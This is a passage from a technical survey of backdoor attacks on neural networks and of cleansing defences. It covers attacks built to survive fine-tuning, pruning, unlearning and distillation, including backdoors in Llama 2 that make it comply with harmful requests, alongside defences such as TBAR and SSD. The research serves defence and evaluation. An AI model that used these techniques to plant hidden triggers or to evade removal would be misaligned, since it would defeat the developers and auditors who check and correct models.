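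Zhu and colleagues favour the explanation that backdoors survive fine-tuning because the network already fits the data. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, and ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. When fine-tuning began, gradients were small for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about as small for neurons with high TAC as for the rest, so dormancy doesn't seem to have protected this backdoor.

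Yet the same procedure cut ASR from 93.8% to 1.7% for BadNets and from 98.9% to 1.3% for WaNet. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old behaviour while training on data that doesn't involve it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. If the normal task also uses that weight, a later update may change it in a way that weakens the backdoor, and clean data provide no training signal to restore it. The risk of losing the backdoor therefore grows with each update.

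How much the network forgets depends on how far its weights move. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor at two learning rates. The backdoor's ASR was 93.3% after fine-tuning at 0.005 and 3.1% at 0.01, while clean accuracy was almost the same (97.3% and 97.2%). A researcher who tried only the lower rate would have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor.

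They also measured the loss at points on a straight line from the weights before a successful repair to the weights after it. Along the line, the loss on clean images stayed level while the loss on triggered images rose. So there were weights close to the backdoored ones that did the normal task equally well without the backdoor.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that an attacker could give a network starting weights with "a nearby local minimum" of the clean loss "that still contains their backdoor". As a precaution, they suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch.

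### Rehearsing the repair

Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), the attack that Pham and colleagues propose, is a way of finding such weights. It requires a supply-chain attacker, who splits the training data into a large set containing poisoned images and a smaller clean set, and trains in two stages:

$$\theta_0=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(D_{\text{mixed}};\,\theta+\epsilon)$$

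$$\theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\ L(D_{\text{clean}};\,\theta)+R(\theta_0,\theta)$$

The first stage plants the backdoor using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the technique that FT-SAM applies to clean data. SAM lowers the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, which moves the weights towards a flat region where small changes to them hardly affect the loss.

The second stage simulates the defender's fine-tuning by training the network on clean images at a low learning rate, with a penalty $R$ against forgetting. By the end, the network fits clean data so well that further fine-tuning produces small gradients.

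The penalty comes from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn one task after another without losing the earlier ones. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the versions they tested, it is

$$R=\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

where $F_j$, taken from a quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on the mixed data rises when weight $j$ changes. If $F_j$ is 5 for one weight and 0.01 for another, moving each by 0.1 costs 0.05 and 0.0001. Training therefore mostly moves weights that the backdoor can do without.

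Pham and colleagues explain the combined effect with an approximate bound. If $\theta_F$ are the weights after the defender's fine-tuning,

$$L_{\text{mixed}}(\theta_F)-L_{\text{mixed}}(\theta_B)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\theta_F-\theta_B\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.3. With a curvature of 10 the loss can rise by 0.45, and with a curvature of 0.1 by only 0.0045. The first stage is meant to keep the curvature low and the second to keep the distance short. The argument is loose, because it treats $\theta_B$ as a minimum of the mixed loss although the second stage trained on clean images.

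The experiments used CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 photographs in ten classes. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training data. Each cell below gives the ASR in percent after the defence, first for conventional poisoned training and then for SBL with EWC.

| Dataset and trigger | Fine-tuning, lower rate | Fine-tuning, higher rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
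|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 14.1 / 100 | 1.8 / 100 | 1.2 / 100 | 2.5 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 58.3 / 100 | 8.5 / 100 | 22.3 / 100 | 33.1 / 100 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 93.3 / 100 | 3.1 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 52.7 / 100 | 1.9 / 100 | 0.2 / 100 | 7.1 / 100 |
| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 6.7 / 99.8 | 10.5 / 76.5 | 5.2 / 74.0 | 6.8 / 86.3 |
| ImageNet-10, Blended | 2.9 / 81.7 | 6.9 / 74.1 | 12.7 / 73.4 | 1.4 / 46.8 |

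The defences achieved nothing on the two sets of small images. Extending fine-tuning to 200 epochs left the BadNets ASR at 100%, and poisoning 1% of the images instead of 10% made almost no difference. The SBL networks were also slightly more accurate on clean images than the conventional ones. There is little doubt that the backdoor caused the high ASR, because the same patch fooled a conventionally trained network only about 2% of the time after repair. The cause is less certain for some of Grond's results.

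The ImageNet-10 results are harder to interpret because the defences greatly reduced the conventional networks' clean accuracy. For BadNets, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate cut it from 89.7% to 51.4%, and FT-SAM cut it to 37.1%. A low ASR is of little use in a network that has lost so much accuracy. It is fairer to compare networks with similar losses. Gentle fine-tuning lowered the conventional BadNets network's clean accuracy by 16 points and left an ASR of 7%, while NAD lowered the SBL network's by 15 points and left an ASR of 74%. The SBL backdoor still survived much better, but it did weaken, and a defender willing to give up more accuracy might have weakened it further.

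### Flatness and rehearsal protect against different defences

Pham and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately, using BadNets on CIFAR-10. The numbers are again ASR in percent.

| Training | Fine-tuning, lower rate | Fine-tuning, higher rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| SAM only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Two stages, no SAM | 96.3 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 6.1 |
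| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training for flatness alone helped the backdoor survive FT-SAM but almost no other defence, while rehearsal alone helped against every defence except FT-SAM. FT-SAM moves a network towards flatter regions, so it may have little to change in a network already in one. These results cover one trigger on one dataset, but they show the risk of judging persistence by a single defence. A tester who used only FT-SAM would have concluded that the SAM-only backdoor could not be removed, although ordinary fine-tuning at the higher rate almost removed it.

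The attacker's second stage, which simulates the defender's fine-tuning, must also use a lower learning rate than the defender does. When it used an equally high rate and no penalty, it removed the backdoor, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 7%. Adding an EWC penalty kept the ASR at 82%, but clean accuracy dropped to 85%.

Ordinary backdoors seem to lack this flatness. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, measured curvature during training on CIFAR-10 and found that networks with any of four backdoors ended in sharper minima than a clean network. They attributed this to the backdoored networks having to learn two different kinds of data at once. This may be why methods that seek flatter minima work on ordinary backdoors, and why they could fail if the attacker has already sought a flat minimum.

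### Hiding in layers that users freeze

Many users download a "teacher" model, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and freeze all but the last few layers during training. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Regula Sub-rosa* that Google and Facebook tutorials of the time recommended training only the last layer.

Their attack, the latent backdoor, links the trigger to the internal features of a class that the teacher doesn't have yet. Suppose the attacker expects a company to build a face-recognition system that includes a certain employee. The attacker collects photos of the employee, picks a layer $K$ that users will probably freeze, and computes a trigger pattern that makes other faces look like the employee's at that layer. The attacker then trains the teacher to minimise

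$$\ell(y,F(x))+\lambda\, D\big(F^{K}(x'),\,\phi\big)$$

where $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger, $F^K$ is the output of layer $K$, $\phi$ holds the employee's typical features at that layer, and $D$ measures the difference between them. Finally the attacker puts the original last layer back, so the published teacher has no output for the employee and no test of its answers can reveal the backdoor. Once the company adds the employee as a class, the layers it trains receive nearly the same features from the employee and from anyone with the trigger, and so give the same answer for both.

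With at most 50 images of the target, the attack success rate in the users' models was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, it averaged between 47% and 92%. The face model was less accurate than one built on a clean teacher (91.8% against 97.4%).

The attack depends on the user following the attacker's advice about which layers to freeze. In the face experiment, the attacker used the 14th of 16 layers, and the attack success rate fell to 0% whenever the user trained any earlier layer. But a user with little data loses accuracy by training many layers.

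Sha and colleagues consider it normal to train the whole network. They left this attack out of their tests because it had performed weakly in their trials, and instead tested BadEncoder, a later attack on networks that turn images into features for other models. Training the whole network for one epoch cut BadEncoder's ASR from 99.8% to 12.7%. But methods of adapting large models that need little compute again leave most of the weights unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports an ASR of 55% for its backdoor after a user adapted an image model by training only 2.5% of the parameters.

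### Setting the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, plant backdoors without poisoned training. They choose neurons that contribute little to clean accuracy, edit the weights so that these neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and connect them to the target class. They then lower each neuron's bias (the "guard bias") until clean images no longer activate it. Training on clean images can't change the weights that feed an inactive neuron, as the gradient formula above shows.

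The idea is sound, but the measured advantage was small. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the handcrafted backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% to 100%, while ordinary poisoned ones kept 82% to 100%. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoor kept a higher ASR than the handcrafted one, 96% against 92%. This fine-tuning was evidently too mild to test persistence.

A guard bias also makes neurons dormant on clean data, and pruning removes dormant neurons. The handcrafted backdoors kept an attack success rate of at least 81% after fine-pruning, but Hong and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, and the guard biases are in the later, fully connected layers. A defender who pruned those layers too might remove more of the backdoor.

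Fine-tuning probably won't remove every backdoor, however long it goes on. Hong and colleagues concede that it must eventually succeed, because it then amounts to training from scratch, but a weight with no gradient never changes unless the training procedure also shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The SBL backdoors were undamaged after 200 epochs. Adding noise to the weights first, as Liu and colleagues suggested, is a more direct way to escape the attacker's starting point. But the handcrafted backdoors stayed more than 98% effective when Hong and colleagues added noise, so a defender might need enough noise to damage the normal task as well.

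A more recent attack on the weights survived fine-tuning better in some models than in others. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at 99% or more in a small convolutional network and a transformer after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data. In a ResNet-18 trained on German traffic signs, where the backdoor was initially weaker, the same fine-tuning cut ASR from 60.8% to 21.9%.

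### Using weights that others rarely change

In federated learning, thousands of devices train a shared model on their own data, and in each round a few of them send weight updates to a server, which averages the updates. An attacker who controls some devices can plant a backdoor by taking part for a while. The backdoor then has to survive the other devices' training, which acts as a removal method even if nobody intends it to.

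Zhang and colleagues designed the Neurotoxin attack for this setting. A small share of the weights accounts for most of each honest device's update, so the attacker finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's averaged update and avoids changing them while training the backdoor. The backdoor therefore ends up in weights that honest devices seldom change.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it keeps an ASR above 50% after the attacker leaves. In one test on CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model mistake unmodified images of one class for another class. Neurotoxin lengthened its lifespan from 116 rounds to 279. The model's clean accuracy rose from 62% to 78% in that time, so honest training was still changing the network a lot, unlike the fine-tuning of a finished model. On CIFAR-100, the lifespan grew from 943 rounds to 1,723.

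Neurotoxin assumes that honest devices will keep changing the same weights. It also needs enough other weights to hold the backdoor. On a next-word prediction task, barring the attack from the 3% of weights that changed most raised the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 187, but barring it from 45% cut the lifespan to one round. A server can respond by adding a little noise to every weight, including those that honest updates miss. In one experiment, this shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13.

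Neurotoxin also flattens the backdoor's loss, although the attacker doesn't train for flatness. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, it lowered the loss's largest curvature from 899 to 210 and lengthened the backdoor's lifespan from 116 rounds to 405.

A backdoor designed to survive ordinary fine-tuning may not survive deliberate removal. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes an earlier study that found existing defences were especially weak against backdoors that were poorly separated from the normal task. Neurotoxin aims for the opposite, placing the backdoor in weights that the normal task leaves alone. This is meant to protect the backdoor from further ordinary training, but it could also make it easier to prune.

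### Fine-tuning harder, and what it costs

The simplest way to counter such backdoors is to move the weights further during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with FT-SAM, which does this, across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The mean attack success rate was 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Mean clean accuracy was about 92% in both cases.

Sha and colleagues' method of repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate was also fast. When a user adapted a downloaded model with a BadNets backdoor to CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning cut ASR from 94.5% to 22.1%. Their method cut it to 9.6% in three epochs, with clean accuracy at 93.6%. On a CIFAR-10 model that the user didn't need to adapt, it cut the ASR of a Blended backdoor from 99.7% to 8.2%. But in that test, Sha and colleagues gave the defender a clean copy of the original training data, at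 least 20 times as much data as most studies allow.

Clean accuracy falls much more on larger photographs. Pham and colleagues' conventional BadNets network on ImageNet-10 lost more than half of its clean accuracy under FT-SAM, and Xu and Koffas found a similar loss with the method's default settings on 200 ImageNet classes. Karim and colleagues try to avoid this by seeking a smoother minimum while discouraging changes to the weights that clean accuracy depends on. They identify those weights by their Fisher information, the same measure the SBL attacker uses to protect the backdoor.

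Against a backdoor trained like SBL's, retraining on images that carry a reconstructed trigger may work better than raising the learning rate. Pham and colleagues tested fine-tuning on clean images, NAD, FT-SAM and pruning, none of which exposes the network to anything like the trigger. Small gradients on clean images protect the backdoor. If trigger inversion found something close to the trigger, the network would misclassify images that carried it, and retraining on them should produce large gradients again.

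## What happens when the defender's information is wrong or incomplete?

Retraining on a reconstructed trigger helps only if the reconstruction resembles the real trigger. Other cleansing methods need a list of the poisoned training examples, a set of clean data, or a clean network to imitate. An attacker who can corrupt this information can make cleansing fail without making the backdoor itself harder to remove.

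### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each class $t$ it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The method flags a class if its mask sum is far below the median for all classes.

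On a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the mask values for a 3 × 3 patch add up to 9. Reproducing a Blended overlay with $\alpha = 0.2$ takes a mask value of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, which adds up to about 205. The search might find a smaller pattern that also works, but it may not be small enough to stand out.

WaNet's trigger is a problem because it bends the image slightly. The change to each pixel depends on the pixels around it, so no fixed pattern reproduces the change on every image. Attacks such as Input-Aware and SSBA compute a different pattern for each image.

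In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran Neural Cleanse against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | Trigger | Before | After Neural Cleanse |
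|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 93.79 | 2.01 |
| Trojan | Patch computed to excite chosen neurons | 99.99 | 2.76 |
| Input-Aware | Different pattern for each image | 99.30 | 0.70 |
| Blended | Faint overlay on the whole image | 99.76 | 99.76 |
| LF | Smooth, faint pattern on the whole image | 99.06 | 99.06 |
| SSBA | Faint change, different for each image | 97.07 | 97.07 |
| WaNet | Slight bending of the image | 98.90 | 98.90 |

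In the last four rows, ASR is the same to two decimal places before and after Neural Cleanse. Any retraining would have changed it at least slightly, so Neural Cleanse almost certainly found no suspicious class and did not repair the model. The mean ASR of 57% across the seven attacks is not representative of any of them.

These backdoors weren't especially hard to remove. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried five other methods on the WaNet network, including NAD, I-BAU and FT-SAM, and each cut the attack success rate below 1%. Neural Cleanse failed on this network because it never started the repair.

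The result for Input-Aware is surprising because its trigger also breaks the assumption of a fixed pattern. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, list both Input-Aware and WaNet as resistant to Neural Cleanse, which agrees with the table for WaNet but not for Input-Aware. One possible explanation is that the search doesn't need to find the attacker's own trigger. A network trained to respond to many different patterns may also respond to a fixed patch that the attacker never used, and retraining against that patch may weaken the response to all of them. Varying the trigger with the image therefore doesn't guarantee that it will escape inversion.

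In Hou and colleagues' attack, the attacker picks $N$ target classes and $M$ triggers for each, and any one of the triggers works alone. Their example is an office building with face-recognition locks, where a thief wants to pass as several different managers. The triggers are ordinary images of the target class, and a neural network trained for the purpose hides them inside other images. The attacker needs access to the training data but not control of training, and poisoning about 2% of the images is enough.

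This causes two problems for a method like Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse recovers one patch per class, so even a successful search could leave the other $M-1$ triggers working. And if more than half of the classes are targets, the median mask sum comes from a target class, so the targets no longer look unusual. Hou and colleagues report that the attack resists Neural Cleanse.

More flexible inversion methods help only partly. BTI-DBF, for example, failed against Blended in Xu and Koffas's tests. A defender whose search finds nothing should therefore try another cleansing method rather than accept the model as clean. She may not need to identify the target class, because Iwahana and colleagues' last-layer method worked well with randomly chosen classes.

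### Unlearning when the defender has found all the poison

A defender who has the training data and has found every poisoned example can retrain from scratch without those examples. This removes their influence completely but takes about as much computation as the original training. Approximate unlearning methods aim for the same result with less.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for training. Some methods continue training on the remaining data, with or without added noise. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. Other methods retrain only the last few layers, or shrink the weights that matter most for the poisoned examples.

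The experiments used a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, an early language model, trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training examples were poisoned, which for CIFAR-10 is 750 of the 50,000 images. The targeted image poison makes the network misclassify particular pictures and has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. The GPT-2 poison is a backdoor that makes the model give the attacker's chosen verdict on reviews containing a trigger word the attacker picks, such as "Disney". None of the eight methods fully removed the targeted image poison, and none of the six tested on GPT-2 removed its backdoor.

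How well a method worked depended heavily on the poison. One of the image poisons lowers accuracy on everything. With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 69.6%, and continued training on the remaining images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining without the poison. But continued training usually failed against the targeted poison. Gradient ascent reduced the targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the accuracy-lowering poison, it left the classifier at 10% accuracy, which is random guessing. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and also found that success at removing poison varied greatly with the type of attack.

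Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a way to measure what unlearning leaves behind. They add random noise $\xi$ to some training images, keep a record of the noise, and later compute

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

for each of those images. Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original, noise-free image, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise's standard deviation. If the network retains nothing of the noise, $I$ averages zero. In one ResNet-18 the average was 0.346 in size before unlearning and 0.234 after it, so about two thirds of the trace remained. A standard privacy test, which guesses from the loss whether an example was in the training data, would have passed most of the methods.

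There are two proposed explanations for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a removal method limited to a few training steps runs out before it can move them back. The second is that clean data may not move the weights in the direction needed to remove the backdoor. Suppose the loss on clean data depends only on a weight $w_1$, and poisoned training has moved another weight, $w_2$, from 0 to 3. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to $w_2$ is zero, so clean data can't move $w_2$ back, however long training continues. The defender has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

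Experiments with linear and logistic regression supported both explanations. These models have a single best set of weights, so one can measure exactly how far and in which direction unlearning should move them. The evidence for deep networks is indirect because they have no single best set. Still, the second explanation fits the SBL backdoors well, which survived fine-tuning because clean images produced almost no gradient.

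### When the list is incomplete

A defender is unlikely to have a complete list of the poisoned examples. A developer might find a few poisoned images by chance, or trace them to one dishonest supplier and miss another. Retraining without the poisoned examples is the ideal method when all of them are known, but *Corrective Machine Unlearning* finds that it fails to remove the poison even when the defender knows 80% of them. If the attacker planted 500 images, 100 would remain in the training data, and the new network would learn the backdoor from those.

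Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a cruder method, did better. It estimates how much each weight matters for the examples the defender has identified as poisoned and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified examples. SSD removed BadNets poison when the defender had identified only 10% of it, probably because every BadNets example carries the same patch and depends on the same weights, which a small sample can reveal. It may work less well against an attack with several triggers if the sample contains only one of them.

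*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires even less information, only one input on which the backdoor has worked. A defender might get this input from an incident, such as an access system admitting a stranger. The method uses influence functions, which give each training example a score estimating how much it contributed to a particular prediction. These scores alone are unreliable for finding poisoned examples in deep networks, so the defender also blurs, rotates or recolours the input image, pairs it with a random label, and recalculates the scores. The scores of poisoned examples drop consistently, while those of clean examples show no clear trend. The method flags training examples whose scores drop sharply under nearly every such change, and the defender then makes the model unlearn them.

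They tested the method on BadNets, on a smooth trigger covering the whole image, and on the triggerless targeted poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues had used. It outperformed five other detection methods in every setting they tried. They also found that SSD loses a lot of accuracy when the list wrongly includes many clean examples, whereas retraining tolerates such mistakes well. SSD therefore suits a short list that the defender is sure of, while retraining suits a long list that also includes doubtful examples.

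*Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, showed that an attacker can plant poison that takes effect only after a deletion request. Deletion can therefore cause harm, although the discussion so far has assumed that deleting poisoned data is at worst useless.

### Clean data that isn't clean

Retraining on "the rest" of the data assumes the rest is clean, and most cleansing methods assume the same of their small trusted set. A defender who draws 2,500 images at random from a CIFAR-10 training set with 1% poison should expect about 25 of them to be poisoned. Fine-tuning on this set would reinforce the backdoor instead of weakening it. Pruning by activity would also go wrong, because the poisoned images would activate the backdoor neurons and make them look useful.

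Looking through the images by hand would probably miss faint overlays and clean-label poison.

Contaminated data can even plant a new backdoor. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on a user who trains a student network to imitate a clean teacher. The attacker alters some of the images in the user's dataset so that the teacher assigns them to the target class, and adds a trigger to the same images. The trigger doesn't affect the teacher's output, but the student learns to associate it with the target class because the two always appear together. The attack worked with 10% of the images poisoned, which would be a lot in a large dataset but is only 50 images in a trusted set of 500. However, the experiments trained new students and didn't repair backdoored networks, so they don't show how much contamination a cleansing method can tolerate.

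CLP avoids the problem because it needs no data, but it left several backdoors working in Xu and Koffas's tests. Collecting a few hundred images from a source the attacker couldn't have reached would be better, even if the images match the original data less closely.

### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

Distillation depends on the teacher as well as the data. NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network, so NAD is less effective against backdoors that plain fine-tuning leaves in place. In tests by Zhu, Liang and Wu, NAD cut the attack success rate to 2.0% for BadNets and 0.7% for WaNet, but left it at 47.6% for Blended, 70.8% for SSBA and 75.5% for LF.

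A user could instead start with a separate clean student and train it to copy the suspect model's outputs on clean data. The trigger never appears in that data, so one might expect the backdoor to stay behind. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, checked this with six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. After distillation on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, the students' ASR was at most 5.7%. One teacher had an ASR of 93.3%, and its student had 2.0%. (The other five teachers had only 10% to 37%, so their backdoors were weak to begin with.)

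De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the choice of trigger words. Attackers usually pick rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Those words hardly ever appeared in Alpaca, so the student learned nothing about how the teacher responded to them.

The T-MTB attack uses a trigger made of several words that are each common in the data users are likely to choose for distillation but seldom occur together. The full trigger almost never appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word alone slightly raises the probability the teacher gives to harmful answers. In this kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words the teacher chose, so these slight shifts add up over many examples. The student ends up with a backdoor that a person would not notice by reading the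 instructions and the teacher's answers.

The attack success rate in the students reached about 60%. By comparison, students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, or 20% when the distillation data was mathematical. The attack often worked even when the user chose a different dataset from the one the attacker had expected. Training the student only on the teacher's written answers, without the teacher's probabilities, should weaken the attack, since the full trigger and its harmful answers are almost absent from the text.

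Image models have a similar problem. *BackWeak* (2025) fine-tunes a backdoor into a clean teacher, using a trigger that has almost no effect on a network without the backdoor. The backdoor passed to students of several designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-50. *BackWeak* also argues that several earlier attacks succeeded mainly because their triggers were strong adversarial perturbations, which would have fooled the students even without a backdoor. As with Grond, a tester needs a clean model for comparison, in this case a student of a clean teacher.

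### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

If poisoned training moves the weights in directions that clean data can't reverse, a defender could try to find those directions and reverse them directly. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, do this with a method called TBAR. The defender first makes the backdoor stronger, by fine-tuning the suspect network on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label. If $\theta_b$ are the suspect network's weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after this step, the repaired weights are

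$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair. If the extra training moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.5, then $\alpha = 2$ moves it from 2.0 to 1.0 instead. Like gradient ascent, this pushes the network away from the poison. But the defender works out the direction once and then chooses how far to go along it, checking the result on a validation set, so she is less likely to wreck the network.

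The method works only if the backdoor and the normal task occupy separate directions in weight space. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that links images with text. They split the weight change from poisoned training into a backdoor part and a remainder. Over a wide range of strengths, the backdoor part mainly affected triggered inputs, and the remainder mainly affected clean ones.

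The tests covered three datasets, with 3% of the training images poisoned using BadNets, Blended or WaNet. When the defender knew the trigger and had 2,000 triggered images, ASR fell from between 91% and 100% to 2% or less in all nine combinations of dataset and attack, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points. For BadNets on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ASR fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. A direction computed from an ImageNet model also removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on two other datasets, including one where the trigger led to a different class.

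Defenders seldom have the trigger, and even a repair that uses the true trigger may leave part of the backdoor in place. When the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses one recovered by inversion. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that this version also removed the backdoors, kept over 90% of clean accuracy, and did better than existing defences for CLIP. But it depends on inversion finding a trigger close enough to the real one, which Neural Cleanse failed to do for the Blended and WaNet attacks.

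An attacker could also try to stop the backdoor and the normal task from being separate in the weights. The pruning-aware attack and Grond both make the two share neurons, which BadNets, Blended and WaNet are not designed to do. Subtracting a backdoor planted by either of the first two attacks could reduce clean accuracy much more.

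## Can the cleansing step itself switch a backdoor on?

Some backdoors stay dormant until a later change to the weights activates them. Let $\theta$ be the weights that the defender inspects and $U(\theta)$ the weights after the change, which might be a deletion of training data, a round of fine-tuning, or compression. The attacker wants

$$f(x';\theta)=y\quad\text{but}\quad f(x';U(\theta))=y_t$$

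where $x'$ is a triggered image, $y$ its correct label and $y_t$ the target class. Clean images should get the right answer both times. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, point out that even a defender who knew the trigger could test it on the original model and find nothing.

### How a deletion request activates a backdoor

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that an organisation erase their data, and a cautious organisation will also remove the data's influence from its models. Someone who contributed training data can therefore change a model by requesting erasure, even if they have no other access to it.

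*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called BAU that uses unlearning to activate a backdoor. The attacker contributes two sets of training images with the same trigger. The poisoned images have the target label, as in BadNets. The camouflage images keep their correct labels and show the trigger more strongly. A network trained on both sets learns to ignore the trigger, so the company that trained it finds no backdoor and deploys it. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage images. After that, only the poisoned images determine how the network responds to the trigger.

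As a simplified example, suppose the poisoned images train the network to add 6 points to the target class's score whenever the trigger is present, and the camouflage images cancel all 6. The network assigns a triggered image to the target class only if the net addition exceeds the correct class's lead. Suppose that lead is under 3 points for 60 of 1,000 test images and under 6 points for 850. Before any camouflage images are deleted, the net addition is 0 points and the ASR is 0%. Deleting half of them leaves a net addition of 3 points and raises the ASR to 6%. Deleting all of them leaves 6 points and raises the ASR to 85%.

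The measured results follow the same pattern. The last three columns give ASR in percent.

| Dataset | Poisoned / camouflage images | Before deletion | Half deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 / 150 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 93.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 50 / 100 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 89.0 |
| Traffic signs | 300 / 600 | 5.1 | 22.1 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 / 100 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 77.7 |

On average, the first half of the deletions raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 10 percentage points and the second half by 72. A company that tested its model only after the first few deletions would see little change in ASR. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 87% throughout.

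In these experiments, the company fully removed the deleted images' influence by retraining from scratch without them, and this caused the backdoor to appear. The retrained network has an ordinary BadNets backdoor, so methods that remove BadNets should work on it. But the company would have to repeat its checks after every batch of deletions. Before the deletions, Neural Cleanse gave the target class an average anomaly score of 1.06, well below its threshold of 2 for flagging a class.

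Splitting the training data makes the attack harder. SISA, an unlearning framework, trains a separate network on each part of the data, so deleting an example requires retraining only one network. It then combines the networks' predictions by vote. With the data split into nine parts, the CIFAR-10 attacker needed 1,500 poisoned and 1,000 camouflage images. The split also lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points.

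### Camouflage without wrong labels

BAU's poisoned images have wrong labels, which a person checking the data might notice. In July 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, presented a clean-label version, in which two generator networks compute a different trigger and a different camouflage pattern for each image. The attacker trains a local stand-in for the company's model, simulates the deletion, and adjusts both generators. One of the terms that the camouflage generator minimises is

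$$1+\frac{\langle g_c,\,g_t\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient from a camouflage image with its correct label, and $g_t$ is the gradient that would push a triggered image towards the target class. The term reaches 0 when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that training on the camouflage undoes progress towards the backdoor.

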